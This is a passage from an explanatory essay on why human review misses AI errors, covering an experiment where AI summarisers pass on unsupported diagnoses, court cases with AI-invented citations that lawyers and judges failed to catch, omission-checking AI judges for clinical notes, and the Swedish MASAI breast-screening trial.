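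A true detail that the clinician chose to leave out counts as unsupported here, so some of the decline is probably wordiness rather than error. Some accuracy may also have been lost. When the insertions made up half of the record, an AI judge rated the reader's accuracy 0.37 points lower on a five-point scale than with copied text.

### Unsupported diagnoses passed on

The second experiment is closer to the cancer example. The researchers picked a diagnosis that appeared nowhere in the patient's record. Qwen first rephrased a passage from one of the notes without changing its meaning, then made a second version that mentioned the diagnosis as possible, suspected or not yet excluded. The two records were otherwise identical. The researchers counted the diagnosis as passed on if the reader mentioned it after reading the second version but not after reading the first.

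Some of the added diagnoses were related to the patient's main illness, meaning they often occur with it, and others were unrelated. Gemma-4-26B passed on 24.6% of the related ones and 16.1% of the unrelated ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. The other readers varied widely.

| Reader | Related, passed on | Unrelated, passed on | Accuracy on original records (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
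| Gemma-4-31B | 31.2% | 23.9% | 2.72 |
| Gemma-4-26B (main reader) | 24.6% | 16.1% | 2.66 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 6.2% | 6.5% | 2.48 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 10.2% | 6.0% | 2.35 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 9.7% | 7.3% | 2.28 |
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 5.8% | 2.5% | 1.92 |

Of the six models that read the records, the two most accurate passed on the most diagnoses, and the least accurate passed on the fewest. Six models are too few to establish a trend, but one is plausible, because a model that reads a record thoroughly is more likely to pick up a possibility mentioned in a single passage. The models were instructed to keep any doubt expressed in the notes, and they turned a possibility into a confirmed diagnosis in at most 0.6% of cases. In a sense they did their job properly, since the record did mention the condition.

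The problem did not show up in the usual quality scores. Liu and colleagues made 70 comparisons of scores with and without the added diagnosis, across the different readers and measures. Two showed a statistically detectable difference, fewer than the three or four expected by chance, and both differences were small. A hospital monitoring its AI summaries with these scores would miss such diagnoses, even with the reader that passed on nearly a third of the related ones.

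One of the researchers, a clinician, checked 24 pairs of summaries from the main reader without knowing which record each came from. He agreed with the AI evaluator about whether the reader had passed on the diagnosis in 22 pairs, but he judged only 14 of the 24 added diagnoses unsupported and considered most of the others reasonable for that patient. The researchers had chosen the diagnoses by searching for billing-code titles and synonyms, so they could have missed conditions that the notes described in other words. The reported rates of 24.6% and 16.1% therefore include some diagnoses that a doctor might have suggested independently.

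The reader passed along seven of the 14 unsupported diagnoses, and the clinician thought that five of those seven would probably lead to unnecessary tests or a change in treatment. The researchers chose equal numbers of pairs in which the evaluator said the diagnosis had and had not carried over, so the share passed along is not an estimate of the usual rate. But the check suggests that the errors could matter to patients.

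The rates also depend on how the diagnosis entered the record. When a different model, Nemotron, wrote the additions, Gemma-4-26B passed on only 10.2% of the related diagnoses and 8.3% of the unrelated ones. Nemotron typically added five or six words, and Qwen added 16. Additions of similar length were passed on at similar rates whichever of the two models wrote them, so a brief aside seems less likely to spread than a full sentence. Most of the additions used the exact title of a billing code, which is not how doctors normally write.

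The study used only synthetic AI text, and nobody knows how often real AI scribes and summarisers add unsupported possibilities to a chart. The readers were models that a hospital could run on its own computers, not the strongest ones available. The study covered only one round of reading and writing, but a real chart may go through many, with each summary becoming material for the next.

The largest difference from hospital practice is that no human reviewed the text between stages. Normally a doctor would sign the first AI text before it entered the record, and some would remove the unsupported diagnosis. Guo and colleagues describe a clinician who edited a plan that said to "definitively rule out or confirm" an irregular heartbeat, so that it mentioned only monitoring, with no confirmed diagnosis. A second doctor, signing the discharge summary, would have a harder task because the chart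 does mention the diagnosis. To discover that it had no basis, she would have to search the rest of the notes for the symptoms or test results that should have prompted it, and find none.

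## Court cases in which several reviewers missed AI errors

When a lawyer files a brief with invented citations, the judge may order everyone involved to explain under oath who wrote it and who checked it. The resulting letters, statements and orders are some of the best evidence of how several reviewers can miss the same AI error. They cover only errors that somebody eventually caught, so they are a poor basis for estimating how often such failures happen.

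### The Sullivan & Cromwell motion

On 9 April 2026, the prestigious American law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency motion in a New York bankruptcy case about the Prince Group, a Cambodian conglomerate. Nine days later Andrew Dietderich, a partner at the firm, wrote to the judge to apologise for errors in the motion, including citations that AI had invented. The Star's *AI 'hallucinations' created errors in court filing, top law firm says*, a reprint of a New York Times report, gives the total as around three dozen errors, while Global Legal Post's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for AI hallucinations in letter to US court* gives 42. The motion attributed passages to cases that do not contain them and misquoted the US Bankruptcy Code.

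The firm had three safeguards. Its lawyers must complete two training modules, which teach them to "trust nothing and verify everything", before they get access to AI tools. It has a policy on using AI, which Dietderich said the people preparing the motion did not follow. It also has a general procedure for reviewing all citations, whether or not AI wrote them. In passages quoted in Legal IT Insider's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for hallucinated material in court filing*, Dietderich wrote that this review missed both the invented citations and other errors that seem to have been at least partly manual. Because the review also missed ordinary mistakes it was designed to catch, this suggests that the invented citations got through at least partly for reasons other than being unusually convincing.

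Lawyers at Boies Schiller Flexner, who represented the Prince Group, found errors that the review had missed. According to The Star, their public filing identified some of the errors, so Sullivan & Cromwell probably found others in its own second review. Opposing lawyers have little reason to list all three dozen errors when a few will discredit the motion.

It is not clear from the coverage who reviewed the citations, how long they had, or whether they knew that AI had helped write the motion. Those details would matter to another firm trying to avoid the same failure, because the remedy depends on whether the reviewers lacked time or didn't know that AI had been used.

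### Lacey v. State Farm

The sanctions order in *Lacey v. State Farm* (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, 2025) gives more of this detail. Michael Wilner, a retired magistrate judge whom the court appointed to handle disputes over evidence, asked both sides for a short brief on whether the insurer could keep certain documents secret. Two firms, Ellis George and K&L Gates, represented the plaintiff.

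A lawyer at Ellis George used several AI tools to produce an outline with citations, and sent it to K&L Gates without mentioning AI. The lawyers there put the material into a brief without asking whether AI had been used. Apparently nobody at either firm checked the citations. About nine of the 27 were wrong in some way, and at least two of the authorities did not exist.

Wilner received the brief at about noon on 14 April 2025. He found some of the cases persuasive and looked several of them up. One opinion did not contain the long quotation that the brief attributed to it, and he could not find another case by citation or name. At about four o'clock he emailed the lawyers about both problems.

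At about the same time, a second version arrived with a note describing the changes as cosmetic. The false quotation was still there, now with a string of stray characters in the middle. A third version, which came at about six, replaced the false quotation with a real sentence from the same opinion but gave the wrong page number. It also replaced the nonexistent California case with a real one from Arizona, but still cited it for a sentence about how California courts behave. About half a dozen other AI errors remained. An associate thanked Wilner for catching the two mistakes and told him that the lawyers had "addressed and updated" the citations.

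The two firms caught none of about nine errors before filing. Wilner caught two on his first reading, when he was reading to decide the dispute rather than to audit the brief. He learned about the rest only after he ordered the lawyers to explain themselves and check every citation. He had looked up only some of the cases, so the two errors he found gave the lawyers good reason to check the others, but they had treated his email as a complete list.

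Wilner also observed that the false citations were roughly right about the law, so an experienced lawyer who judged the brief by whether it sounded right might have approved it. He wrote that he had nearly included the invented material in one of his own orders. He threw out the plaintiff's briefs, denied her request for the documents, and ordered the firms to pay $31,100.

### Corrections that kept the errors

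In several cases, lawyers did not review a draft carefully enough even after learning that it contained an invented citation. By then they knew that the draft was unreliable and that a judge was watching, so this should have been the most careful review it received.

In a dispute over legal fees in Delaware's Court of Chancery, the defendants pointed out on 27 January 2026 that the plaintiffs' brief contained fictitious citations and fabricated quotations. According to the judge's opinion in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (Will, 2026), the plaintiffs' lawyer filed a corrected brief the next day, in which he had removed the quotation marks from the false statements of law but kept the statements. For example, it still cited a 2002 case for the idea that fiduciaries almost always have a financial stake in the organisations they serve. That case is about spending company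 money for personal benefit and does not contain the idea.

This kind of correction makes an error harder to find, because searching for the quoted words no longer exposes it. The defendants' lawyers read the cases, wrote to the court again, and reported similar problems in another of the plaintiffs' briefs. The plaintiffs' lawyer replied that the authorities were real and supported his arguments, and complained that his opponents had not raised the matter with him first.

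Unlike the *Lacey* brief, this one had been through a citation check. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the errors got through, based on Will's ruling of 13 November. A partner used an AI search tool to help draft and condense the arguments, then gave the citations to a junior attorney and a paralegal to check. He filed the brief without checking the authorities himself. The partner chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, the firm's policy required an experienced lawyer to review AI output, and more than 200 employees had completed its training on AI ethics. Will fined him $2,500 and excused the firm because of its safeguards.

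A federal court in Oregon dealt with a similar correction in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*. The lawyers deleted the invented cases but left the statements of law that those cases had supported. The court called this a coverup, according to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* reports that a lawyer in Alabama promised the state's Supreme Court that he would not cite made-up cases again, then cited more of them in the next sentence.

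In *Cork v Smith*, an English insolvency case, a junior associate used AI without the responsible lawyers' knowledge. Goodman reports that when the judge queried a citation, the associate answered with a second AI-generated text, which was inaccurate and potentially misleading. The judge obtained the transcript of the associate's session with the AI tool, and it contained repeated reminders to check citations against authoritative sources. The firm, Pinsent Masons, apologised and referred itself to the solicitors' regulator.

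Unlike ordinary reviewers, these lawyers had a motive to play down the problem, so their corrections are weak evidence of how well people check drafts in general. They are better evidence that, after a reviewer flags one mistake, the person responsible may fix it and consider the review finished.

### Reviewers who relied on each other

Most of the people in these chains could rely on someone else. The K&L Gates lawyers had received research from another law firm, and the Delaware partner had two people checking his citations. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI errors, *AI Hallucination Cases*. It includes several decisions from May 2025 in which one person prepared the text and another filed it without checking it.

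| Case | Who prepared the text | Who filed it unchecked | Invented cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Garner v. Kadince*, Utah | An unlicensed law clerk, using ChatGPT | The firm's lawyers | At least 1 |
| *Ramirez v. Humala*, New York | A paralegal | A lawyer | 4 of 8 cited |
| *Versant Funding v. Teras*, Florida | A lawyer new to using AI for legal work | Local counsel, who also signed | 1 |
| *Keaau v. Lawrence*, Hawaii | A lawyer hired by the day | The lawyer responsible for the case | 1 |

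The lawyer in *Ramirez* had trusted an experienced paralegal, and the lawyers in *Garner* did not know that anybody had used AI. Their trust might have been reasonable before AI, when a clerk who cited cases had normally at least seen them. A partner who skipped the check was then relying on work that somebody had done, whereas nobody may have opened the cases cited in an AI draft.

Adding reviewers may not fix this, because Athey and colleagues' argument about relying on an AI applies equally to relying on a colleague. Suppose three independent reviewers could each find 70% of errors, but each relaxes because of the other two and finds only 20%. Together they miss 51% of errors, while a single reviewer who knows that nobody else will look misses 30%. These figures are invented, but they show that several reviewers can miss more errors than one, even if each of them catches some.

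Lawyers from another state often have to file through local counsel, a lawyer admitted to the local court. Local counsel are an extreme case because they may see the document only when it is finished. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a brief in Delaware's federal court that cited authorities AI had invented. The local lawyer said he had received the brief at the last minute, but took responsibility. The magistrate judge found that all three lawyers had broken the rules of professional conduct but fined only the other two. In *Versant*, by contrast, the judge fined the local lawyer $500 and the lawyer who had used AI $1,000.

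Punishing local counsel gives them a reason to insist on seeing briefs earlier, but it doesn't help a lawyer who already has the brief and only ten minutes to file it. A lawyer who signs under those conditions becomes responsible for the brief without having had time to review it much.

Sometimes the client writes the first draft. In *Couvrette*, one of the plaintiffs had apparently drafted the briefs that her lawyer filed. *Use of AI hallucinated cases results in 100K in penalties* reports that she gave the court no evidence that she had reason to think he was verifying her drafts. The court held her and the lawyer responsible together and dismissed the plaintiffs' claims.

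### Errors that judges missed or introduced

Wilner avoided relying on an invented case by looking it up, but in *Shahid v. Esaam*, a Georgia divorce case, a trial judge signed an order that cited two nonexistent cases. The husband's lawyer appears to have written the order for the judge, as is common. When the wife pointed out the false citations on appeal, the lawyer responded with a brief containing 11 more citations that were invented or irrelevant. In June 2025, Georgia's Court of Appeals cancelled the order, sent the case back and fined the lawyer $2,500.

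In *Shahid*, the lawyer who drafted the order and the judge who signed it both missed the errors. The judge's signature also made the errors more dangerous, because other people have to obey an order and may cite it. If the wife had not appealed, the order would probably have stood.

Judges' staff can introduce errors too. In July 2025, two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew rulings after lawyers for the losing side questioned them. Neals's opinion contained false quotations and misstated the outcomes of cases. Wingate's order named people who had nothing to do with the lawsuit. In letters made public that October, Neals said an intern in his chambers had used ChatGPT, and Wingate said a law clerk in his had used Perplexity. Both said the court had released a draft before their usual review of citations.

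The two chambers skipped their review stage, while Sullivan & Cromwell carried out its review but missed the errors. Better training for citation checkers might have helped the law firm but would not have helped the judges, who needed a way to stop unreviewed drafts from going out. In November 2026, a New York state senator introduced a bill that would make it misconduct for a judge to knowingly or recklessly use fabricated legal authority. Brinsa notes that the bill also covers materially false descriptions of real decisions, the kind of error that remained after the correction in Delaware.

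A judge deciding a case will probably look up the authorities that matter most. Wilner looked up the false ones because they seemed to support the plaintiff strongly. In *Newbern v. Desoto County School District*, a Mississippi case that Charlotin summarises, the court became suspicious because the invented cases fitted the argument so much better than the others. Focusing on the most important authorities is a sensible use of limited time, but it makes judges better at catching central errors than peripheral ones. The Utah court in *Garner* warned that judges cannot be expected to verify every citation.

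### Charlotin's count

eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) reported that Charlotin's database grew from 149 cases to 690 in about six months. Goodman gives a figure for June 2026 and Vaquill gives one for October. The last column below is calculated from the totals.

| Date | Cases listed | Added per quarter since the previous date |
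|---|---|---|
| 9 June 2025 | 149 | – |
| 16 December 2025 | 690 | about 260 |
| 9 June 2026 | 1,598 | about 470 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | about 430 |

In spring 2026, Charlotin told Scientific American that the number of decisions had levelled off at around 350 to 400 a quarter, after appearing to grow exponentially the previous autumn. The later totals fit a plateau reasonably well, though they are slightly higher than his figure, perhaps because they include older decisions that he found late.

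A plateau could be good news, since lawyers' use of AI has risen steeply. Lawyers may be checking more carefully, or the tools may be producing fewer fake cases. But judges may also have stopped writing about an error that no longer surprises them, and opponents may have stopped reporting minor ones. The total alone doesn't show which of these explanations apply.

Many of the cases involved no professional reviewer. In October, Vaquill counted 1,492 American entries, of which 885 (59%) concerned people representing themselves and 587 (39%) involved lawyers. The lawyers' entries rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, Lee (2026) classed 64% of his first 100 entries as involving people representing themselves, 18% as involving lawyers or their teams, and the rest as mixed or unclear. Lee,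 a barrister, includes suspected and disputed cases, and he warns that these percentages do not give the relative error rates of the two groups.

Nobody knows how many AI-assisted documents each group files. Brinsa describes an attempt by Stanford researchers to estimate this for complaints, the documents that open lawsuits. In Santa Clara County, California, the estimated share of lawyers' complaints with signs of AI assistance rose from about 5% in 2024 to about a third in 2026. But the estimate is fragile, because changing one setting in the detection software raised the share it flagged in one sample from about 10% to about 98%. Even an exact figure would count all AI-assisted documents, including those without errors.

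### How an error gets into the records

Before an error can appear in Charlotin's database, it has to survive every review before filing. Somebody then has to notice it, and a court has to discuss it in a decision. If *N* is the number of filings that contain AI errors, *s* the share in which somebody notices an error, and *w* the share of those that lead to a decision in the database, then

recorded cases = *N* × *s* × *w*.

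If *w* is one half and the database gains 400 cases a quarter, there could be 1,000 faulty filings a quarter, with people noticing errors in 80% of them, or 10,000, with people noticing errors in 8%. The database count is therefore equally consistent with people catching most errors and with people missing nearly all of them.

The kinds of error in the database are also unrepresentative. Social Science Space reports that fabricated citations are the most common type, ahead of misrepresented precedents and false quotations. They are also the easiest to prove. Suppose 100 briefs cite an invented case and another 100 misstate a real one, and readers notice 60% of the first kind and 10% of the second. The records would contain 60 invented cases and 10 misstatements, so misstatements would make up 14% of the recorded errors but half of the actual ones. Omitted authorities are even less likely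 to appear, because Charlotin's database tracks content that AI produced.

This selection also means that the cases can't show whether policies and training work. Sullivan & Cromwell and the Delaware firm both had policies and training and still filed false citations. But if another firm's training led an associate to catch an invented case before filing, there would be no letter to a judge and no entry in the database. To find out whether training helps, researchers would need to compare error rates in firms with and without it, including errors caught before filing.

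The cases are more useful for showing that a particular failure can happen. One well-documented brief is enough to show that two large firms can each leave the checking to someone else, or that a lawyer can remove quotation marks and think that solves the problem. The cases also record details that experiments leave out, such as last-minute filings and drafts that move between firms.

### Why an opponent is a good check

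Opposing lawyers found the errors in the Sullivan & Cromwell motion and twice found errors in the Delaware case. They have a stronger reason to look for errors than the people who reviewed the document before filing. In Athey and colleagues' model, disliking a proposed answer is a reason to check it. Opposing lawyers dislike the brief's conclusion, and their clients pay them to attack it even when the other side's work is usually good.

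The opposing lawyer also starts from different material. An associate and a partner may share the same outline and theory of the case, so they may both overlook a decision that undermines it. The opposing lawyer has done separate research to support the other side and may already have found that decision. This makes her especially useful for catching omissions, which earlier reviewers find hard to see.

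But opposing lawyers do not always catch or report false citations. In *Nuvola v. Wright* (2025), the court found nonexistent cases in the defendant's brief through its own research. The plaintiff's lawyers had not mentioned these cases, and the judge asked the lawyers why. In a Pennsylvania case between IBSpot.com and Lifetime Well, the judge had already seen several false citations and was drafting an order about them. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania, he waited to see whether the other side would also cite false cases. The other side cited none, but it flagged only one nonexistent quotation. Its lawyers may have missed the other errors or decided that one was enough.

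Sometimes the opponent has no chance to help catch errors. In *Lacey*, both sides submitted their briefs at the same time, so Wilner read the false citations before State Farm's lawyers could respond. In the Los Angeles debt cases that Worledge and colleagues audited, there was usually no opponent. Each side of a contract usually has a lawyer, but both clients want to sign.

When a doctor signs a clinical note, no opposing party is looking for errors in it. An insurer might gain from exposing a false entry such as "lungs clear", but it has only the note to go on. The patient may remember that nobody listened to her chest, and an error could harm her more than anyone else. But she isn't paid to check the note, and she may never read it or know which lines matter. A lawyer with a reason to challenge every sentence normally gets involved only if the patient sues, after the harm has happened.

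Official action on AI errors in medicine can also take the form of a settlement with a vendor rather than a sanctions order. In September 2024, the attorney general of Texas announced one with Pieces Technologies, whose software summarised patients' conditions for hospital staff. The company had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, and the attorney general concluded after an investigation that its accuracy figures were probably wrong. The company denied wrongdoing. The case was about what the vendor had told hospitals, so it did not involve reconstructing how doctors and nurses missed the errors in a particular summary. A hospital that wanted an account like Wilner's would have to start from one faulty note and ask everyone who had handled it what they checked.

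## Tests of redesigned review

If doctors overlook omissions, software could look for them by comparing the draft note with the transcript. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox and colleagues found that the usual AI reviewers, or judges, detect omissions little better than chance, but that a different way of asking works better.

### Checking a note one fact at a time

Fox and colleagues started with notes that recorded every important fact in the transcript, then made 293 faulty versions, each missing one fact. A hospital has no perfect copy to compare with a draft, so a judge's usefulness depends on how often it flags faulty notes and how often it mistakenly flags complete ones. The best ordinary judge flagged 8.3% of the faulty notes and 6.5% of the complete ones, so its flags barely distinguished between them.

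The likely reason is that an omission leaves no text to examine. The judge can check a line about a rash against the transcript and find that nobody mentioned one, but a draft that leaves out an allergy has no such line to check. Fox and colleagues cite a 2025 test in which Fu and colleagues gave language models an original text and an edited copy side by side. On average, the models scored 56.9% lower at finding removed passages than at finding added ones.

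Better instructions helped only a little. The instructions for the judge that Fox and colleagues' company uses in its product stated that "omissions are NOT errors". Deleting that line did not help. Telling the judge to report omissions raised the share of faulty notes it flagged to 25.6%, but the judge also flagged 12.1% of complete notes.

The method that worked better replaces one vague question with many specific ones. An AI model first lists the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note. It then drops weak or duplicate items and grades how serious it would be to omit each remaining fact. Finally, it checks whether the note includes each one, such as the patient's allergy to clindamycin, an antibiotic. If any fact graded critical is missing, the software flags the note and names the fact.

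| Type of judge | Faulty notes flagged | Complete notes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One general question, scored from 0 to 10 | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| One general question, answered yes or no | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Facts checked separately | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Facts listed and checked in a single request | 36.9% | 6.2% |

Having the list accounted for only about a third of the improvement. The rest came from making the model answer separately for each fact. How the software combines the answers also matters. A note has about 38 facts to check, so one missing allergy hardly changes the percentage of facts recorded. The software found 7.6% of the omissions when it flagged notes with a low percentage, and 20.6% when it used the same answers to flag any note missing a critical fact, with no more false alarms.

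The single-request version costs about five cents a note, a tenth of the price of separate checks. But it returns only a score, so the doctor knows that something may be missing but has to reread the whole note to find out what.

Both versions miss most omissions, especially when the fact appears elsewhere in the note. The single-request version flagged 53% of notes that had lost the fact completely, 28% of those that kept a fragment, and 7% of those that stated the fact again elsewhere. The separate checks flagged none of the 57 notes in that last group. Leaving these notes unflagged is correct in a sense, because they do contain the fact, but it was nearly always under a different heading. A doctor who looks only at the allergy list could still prescribe the wrong drug. Fox and colleagues suggest checking each section of the note separately, but have not tested this.

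The improvement may also depend on the model. The main tests used a GPT model that did not reason before answering. When asked one general question, a Gemini model that did reason flagged about 20% of the faulty notes, with few false alarms. Hospitals with stronger models may therefore gain less from the list.

The test may also be circular, because Fox and colleagues built their faulty notes from lists of facts and then tested a checker that makes such lists. To partly address this, Fox, a physician, judged ten notes on which the separate checks and the best ordinary judge disagreed, without knowing which verdict came from which. He agreed with the separate checks on all ten. But he designed the study and has a commercial interest in it, though others can repeat the test using the published prompts and judgements.

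A harder test used 261 notes from real scribes, 87 of which had an omission that the earlier audit had confirmed. False alarms rose to 22% for the separate checks and 44% for the single request, though some of these alarms were probably real omissions that the strict audit had excluded. After the researchers reset the single-request version's threshold on these notes, it flagged 32.2% of the notes with a confirmed omission and 5.2% of the others, compared with 29.9% and 9.8% for the best ordinary judge. Its main advantage on real notes was therefore fewer false alarms, since it found only slightly more omissions.

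Suppose a hospital runs the single-request version on 1,000 drafts, and 154 have an important omission, the share in Fox and colleagues' audit. At those rates, the software would flag about 50 of the 154 and miss the other 104. It would also flag about 44 drafts that have no important omission. A doctor who followed up every flag would find an important omission in roughly half of the flagged drafts, which seems worth the effort.

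The benefit depends on what the doctor does with unflagged notes. If a doctor who finds 30% of omissions on her own keeps reading as carefully as before, and her misses are independent of the software's, together they find about 53%. If she reads only the flagged notes, they find 32%, hardly more than she finds alone. Fox and colleagues did not test how doctors respond to flags, so it is unclear which result is more realistic.

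The hospital would also need a separate checker for false statements, because looking for each expected fact does not reveal invented ones. The list of expected facts comes from the transcript, so it cannot include anything that nobody said aloud.

### Citation checkers

Checking whether a cited case exists is easier to automate, because the citation is on the page and nobody has to decide whether it was important enough to include.

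UNC Law Library says that using automated citation checkers and finding and reading the case can both help lawyers avoid invented authorities. Scientific American reports that Charlotin has created an AI-powered checker called Pelaikan. His database of court decisions therefore also advertises this kind of product, although the decisions are public and anyone can verify them. Neither UNC Law Library nor Scientific American gives a detection rate for any citation checker.

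To confirm that a cited case exists, a checker has to compare the case's name as well as its citation numbers. American citations identify a case by volume and page, and an AI can attach an invented name to a real volume and page. A checker that looked up only the numbers would accept the fake case. UNC Law Library reports that Westlaw and Lexis have occasionally linked a fake case to the real case with the same citation.

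Lexis plans to label suspected fakes as invented citations, invented names on real citations, invented quotations, or invented holdings. Software can detect the first three mostly by matching text, but detecting an invented holding requires working out what the court decided. A partner who sees a clean report may not realise that the software checked only for the first three.

A missing legal authority is even harder to detect, because there is no transcript of everything that belongs in a brief. Software that repeated the research might miss the same case.

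Known fakes seem easier to contain. The 2023 sanctions order has the fabricated opinion attached. UNC Law Library reports that by June 2026, other courts had cited the order more than 250 times, but only one had cited the fabricated opinion itself, in a decision disciplining a lawyer. The databases' warnings may have helped, but a judge had already exposed this fake.

### Writing before reading the draft

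Reviewers could also form their own view before they see what the AI wrote. Psychologists call this cognitive forcing. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested several versions in *To Trust or to Think*. Some participants made a decision before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait 30 seconds for it, and some saw it only if they asked. The researchers concluded that such designs can reduce overreliance on AI.

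*Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe* (Talwalkar, 2026) reports a trial with clinical notes at Yale. All 104 first-year medical students examined an actor playing a patient and wrote a note without the AI scribe. Afterward, 47 student volunteers each received a note that the scribe had made from the recording of their visit and used it to revise their own. Fourth-year students scored both versions on ten elements without knowing that the notes came in pairs.

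The scores changed little except in the section on the patient's main complaint, where the average fell from 69.1 to 59.6 out of 100. Full marks there required saying how long the symptoms had lasted, and only 8 of the 47 AI notes did so in that section. Some students evidently copied the omission after writing a better version themselves. Talwalkar suggests that writing first may have protected the students from over-relying on the AI in the rest of the note.

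The trial can't show whether writing first helped, because no group saw the AI note first. Writing first would have been very useful if such a group's scores had fallen by 15 points, but would have made no difference if they had also stayed the same.

The evidence for no change is also weaker than it looks. The average score fell on nine of the ten elements, by about three points overall. Every drop except the one for the main complaint could easily be due to chance, but the trial was run without calculating how many students were needed to detect a small effect. Most of the original notes already scored so well that the AI had little room to improve them. The raters also judged only whether each section was acceptable and did not count the false statements or omissions that the students had let through.

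As in the trial of law students revising memos, weak writers tended to improve and strong writers tended to get worse. Nine of the 12 students with the lowest original scores did better the second time, and eight students in the top quarter did worse. Talwalkar warns that this may reflect only luck in the first score.

Other evidence is mixed. Writing first may have helped the physicians in Seoul spot the invented splint, but the AI's wrong answers still misled many of those in Chanda and colleagues' study after they had answered first. Committing to an answer probably helps most when reviewers have a reason to trust their own answer, such as having been in the room.

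A doctor who writes the whole note first has no use for a scribe. Instead, she could jot down only the most important facts before opening the draft, such as allergies, changes in medication and which parts of the body she examined. This would give her a short list of things to look for, like the one in Fox and colleagues' checker. She could also catch the false "lungs clear", because her list would come from what she did and not only from what the microphone recorded.

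### Warnings, feedback and pay

Telling people that AI makes mistakes takes almost no effort. Researchers at Boston University warned students that ChatGPT often summarises academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex mathematics, then gave them both kinds of task. According to Scientific American, students warned about summaries were significantly more likely to verify them. The warning about mathematics made no significant difference to whether students checked those answers, and few did.

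Some students said they already trusted ChatGPT's mathematics, and some said they checked less because of the time limit, which imitated a real deadline. Chi B. Vu, one of the researchers, concluded that "awareness alone isn't enough". The reported result also covers only whether students checked, not whether they found the errors, so even the warning that worked may have increased checking more than it improved their work.

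Warnings have had very different effects in other experiments. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), they reduced AI's persuasive effect on political attitudes by about 48% across two experiments with 3,208 people. But in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, a warning lowered people's general trust in AI-generated information without significantly reducing a misleading article's influence on their reasoning. A simple disclaimer that AI content may be misleading had no effect.

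Resisting persuasion is also easier than reviewing a draft, because a voter can give less weight to an argument they distrust, while a doctor who distrusts a note still has to find out which line is wrong. The AI tool's repeated reminders did not prevent the errors in *Cork v Smith*, so adding another reminder under every draft is unlikely to help much.

Feedback and pay give people stronger reasons to check. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave of the Wharton School ran three experiments with 1,372 people in total. Participants solved puzzles that tempt people into a quick wrong answer, and could consult an AI assistant. The researchers secretly controlled whether its answer was right.

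PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that in the first experiment, people without the assistant got about 46% of the puzzles right. With the assistant, accuracy rose to 71% when its advice was right and fell to about 31% when its advice was wrong. Participants who opened the chat followed wrong advice about 80% of the time. Having the assistant also made participants more confident, even when it had misled them.

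In the third experiment, participants earned money for correct answers and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. They deferred less to the faulty AI, but it still made them less accurate than people without it. People who were good at checking could have ignored the AI's wrong answers, so the lower accuracy means that much of the problem remained despite the feedback and payment.

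These people could still have been better off using the AI than ignoring it. If the effects in the first experiment held for any mix of right and wrong answers, the assistant would improve average accuracy as long as it was right more than 37.5% of the time. Most AI drafts are far more accurate than that. A doctor can therefore be right to rely on an AI scribe most of the time and still pass on most of its errors.

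Puzzles also have answers that a researcher can reveal at once, while a doctor seldom learns that she signed a false statement. With the planted errors that Yin and colleagues propose, the hospital would know where the errors were and could immediately tell the doctor whether she had caught them, or pay her for doing so. But the software would have to remove any she missed before the note entered the patient's record.

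### AI in place of a second radiologist

The largest test of replacing human checks is the Swedish MASAI trial of breast screening. In European screening programmes, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Researchers randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to this double reading or to screening in which AI decided how many radiologists would read the images.

In the trial that Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) describe in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, the AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, about 7% of the total. The radiologists could see the score from the start. The AI also marked suspicious areas, but the marks stayed hidden until the radiologist had finished reading the images and turned them on.

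This resembles Agarwal and colleagues' method of dividing cases by the AI's confidence, except that the AI removed only a second reader, so a person still read every examination.

The table combines these results with those of *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), a two-year follow-up that counted interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years. The numbers of interval cancers come from the published rates.

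| | Two radiologists | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 52,872 | 53,043 |
| Cancers found at screening | 262 | 338 |
| Interval cancers | 93 | 82 |
| Share of these cancers found at screening | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| False alarms | 765 | 772 |
| Readings by radiologists | 109,692 | 61,248 |

With AI, radiologists found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower. That difference could be due to chance, but the trial did show that AI did not raise the rate by more than 20%, the limit the researchers had set in advance. This is strong evidence that removing a human check can be safe when the replacement is good.

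The share of cancers found rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, mainly because radiologists found 76 more cancers with AI. There were only 11 fewer interval cancers, which appear between screenings, so most of the additional cancers would presumably have been found at a later screening or perhaps never have caused harm. Finding them early may still help, and many were small invasive tumours.

The radiologists also used their own judgment. They had instructions to call back women in the top 1% or so of risk unless the finding was obviously a false alarm, yet they called back only 38.9% of them. Hernström and colleagues wanted the score to affect how radiologists read the images. A radiologist who knows that a group of images contains more cancers should miss fewer of them, which might counteract the tendency to overlook rare targets.

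The radiologists showed no sign of getting worse with practice. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the results for the first 80,033 women, when the AI group had about 20% more cancers found, compared with 29% more at the end. The increase may be due to chance, but Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists learned to use the AI and came to trust it more as they saw what happened to the women they called back. If so, greater trust improved their work because they learned from this feedback when it was justified.

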